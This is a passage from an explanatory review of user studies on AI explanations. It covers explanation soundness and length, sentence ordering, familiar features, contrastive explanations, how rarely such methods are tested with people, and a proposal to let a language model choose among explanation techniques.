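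Researchers have tested some choices directly on users. In an early study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The explanations varied in *soundness* (how truthfully each part described the system) and *completeness* (how much of the system they described).

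The recommender used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, moderately sound ones showed a single tree that approximated them, and the least sound showed a tree with only one feature. More complete explanations included more of the listeners with similar tastes, the system's confidence, and in some cases an overview of the whole process. After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it. The team scored their understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones.

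Kulesza and colleagues expected explanations of medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most people who got them had some of the lowest scores. Three of the top four scores came from people whose explanations were both very sound and very complete. Sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst scores. People with complete but unsound explanations found them the most worth the effort of reading, but this group also had the three lowest trust scores. One person in the group couldn't understand why the system "keeps going back to" loudness.

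With four or five people per group, these results are only suggestive. They suggest that explaining a complicated decision by one convenient feature is risky, but they don't show that more information is always better. Only two people mentioned the system's confidence, so including it seems to have added little. Everyone at some point thought the system had information it didn't, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a complete list of the features it could use.

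### Length, order and familiar words

Larger studies give more support to brevity. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which larger explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction. Canizales and colleagues cite a study of concept-based explanations by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts, but accuracy was highest with at most eight. Either limit would allow all three AXps in the loan example, and even the full list of five features.

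How a long explanation is presented may matter as much as its length. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations that participants either saw all at once or opened step by step. The detailed version shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than the summaries. People who opened it step by step took in significantly more content than the summary groups while reporting a similar mental load. Participants found the summaries more comfortable, but the researchers warn that ease of use doesn't make an explanation adequate. A bank could apply this by showing {U, D} first, stating clearly that other combinations also led to the refusal, and letting the reader open them.

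Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, changed nothing but the order of the sentences. Their 122 participants first wrote about four products and services, such as a phone plan. A program estimated which kinds of information each person emphasised, for example price or travel. It then ordered the six sentences of new explanations to match, mostly by putting the kinds that person had stressed first. Each participant read four explanations, one in each kind of order, and answered two questions about each after it had disappeared from the screen:

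| Basis for the order | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| The reader's own earlier writing | 86.5% |
| Another participant's writing | 66.0% |
| The average of all other participants | 63.9% |
| A language model's choice, given the reader's profile | 73.0% |

That is a large effect for a change of order, though it comes from a single study of volunteers. Although the order improved understanding, it had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation. The sentences described the recommended film or concert, not how a model reached its recommendation. Because readers couldn't look back at the text, the questions partly tested memory.

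Another way to help readers is to choose features they understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, asked people to rate the features in two data sets, one about customers who leave a phone company and one about smokers. They then trained two models on each data set, one using the five most informative features and the other using the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. For smokers, this replaced two blood measurements with age and weight, and accuracy barely changed.

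When 59 people rated explanations from both models on a scale from 10 to 50, the ratings differed by only 1.03 points for the phone company and 0.08 for the smokers, and neither difference was statistically significant. But when another 60 people chose which of two explanations they understood better, they picked the one with familiar features about 62% of the time for the phone company and 67% for the smokers. Direct comparison is more sensitive to small differences, which could explain why the results conflict. Neither test measured whether people actually understood more. The method does have one clear advantage over filtering a finished model's explanations. The second model uses only the five familiar features, so its explanations don't hide any obscure ones.

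### Using what readers already think

*Selective Explanations* (Lai and colleagues, 2023) used readers' own judgements to decide what to emphasise. In the first experiment, three groups of about 40 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. Two of the groups first went through ten other reviews. People in one group wrote down the words they considered important, and people in the other marked whether they agreed with the AI's highlights. A program then predicted which highlighted words each person would consider irrelevant and greyed them out.

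Compared with the control group, both groups found the AI more helpful and felt they understood it better, but they also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because of the extra work. The selection had no significant effect on accuracy, or on how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. If anything, those who had written their own lists did slightly worse. They had supplied only 11 words each on average, against 52 in the other group, and their most common choices were all words of praise. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews and most of the mistakes were on two of them, so the experiment was a weak test of accuracy. It does show that people can prefer selected explanations even when their decisions don't measurably improve.

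Of Iser's criteria, contrast has the best evidence. Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked people to choose exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive one compares pilates with resistance training, which a model of earlier participants' choices predicts many people would pick, and explains only why pilates is better for flexibility.

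The 628 participants each did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of four kinds of AI help or with none, then five more alone. Those given explanations that anticipated the likely mistake improved their own skills more than those given ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The system used an average of what other people had chosen, without information about what any individual was thinking. This is a practical answer to the objection that a system rarely has information about its listener. A bank could likewise collect refused applicants' beliefs about their refusals, which its data on applicants doesn't contain, and address the most common ones first.

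Selecting explanations by these criteria can help only if people read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared highlighting, bar charts, longer texts and no explanation. Participants did well on the task and improved together with the AI, but they often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly didn't look at them in detail.

The experiments above varied length, order, familiarity and contrast. None compared a cause that covers many cases with one that covers few, or a rare cause with a common one, so they don't help the bank decide whether to cite the renting or the bankruptcy.

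### How rarely researchers ask readers

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". The researchers read those 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their method with people.

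The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "test", "trial" or "interview", but not before "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as untested. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users.

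The existing tests vary in quality. Of the 128 papers with tests, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Among the papers without a test, many implied that their explanations were obviously clear because they were short or in plain language. Suh and colleagues object that even short texts in a reader's own language can be confusing.

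### Who should choose the kind of explanation?

Before anybody can choose between the debts and the bankruptcy, someone has to decide what kind of explanation to give. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that we can't expect users to do this. For a medical scan, for instance, one tool highlights the regions that influenced the result, another shows what change would have altered it, and a third retrieves similar scans. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

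1. Different techniques answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve what a particular person is unsure about.
2. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional systems require somebody to pick a technique.
3. We can't assume that users know which technique answers their question.
4. Users' choices are therefore unreliable, and they may end up with an explanation that doesn't address what they wanted to know.

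The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. We can't conclude that people lack a skill just because we can't assume they have it, and the support for step 3 is mostly indirect. For example, researchers had to write a standard list of the questions that users ask about AI, and people who applied the list found some questions hard to tell apart. Vlases and Morrison themselves suggest studies to find out whether users choose badly.

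They propose letting users ask in their own words and having a language model pass each question to a suitable tool. They sketch a version for medical images, in which the model Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses among four techniques. Users who know what they want can still pick a technique themselves.

The language model would face some of the same difficulty as the users. It would have the question but wouldn't know what the user is uncertain about. Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to reapply or may suspect discrimination. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before choosing, which would also supply some of the information about the listener that Harding and colleagues' model requires. But if the system chose the wrong tool, a user who couldn't have picked the right one might not notice.

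The paper reports no test of the proposal. It suggests a future comparison between users who have the language model's help and users who choose among the techniques themselves. Even if the language model always chose the right kind of explanation, the bank would still have three AXps to choose from for its applicant.
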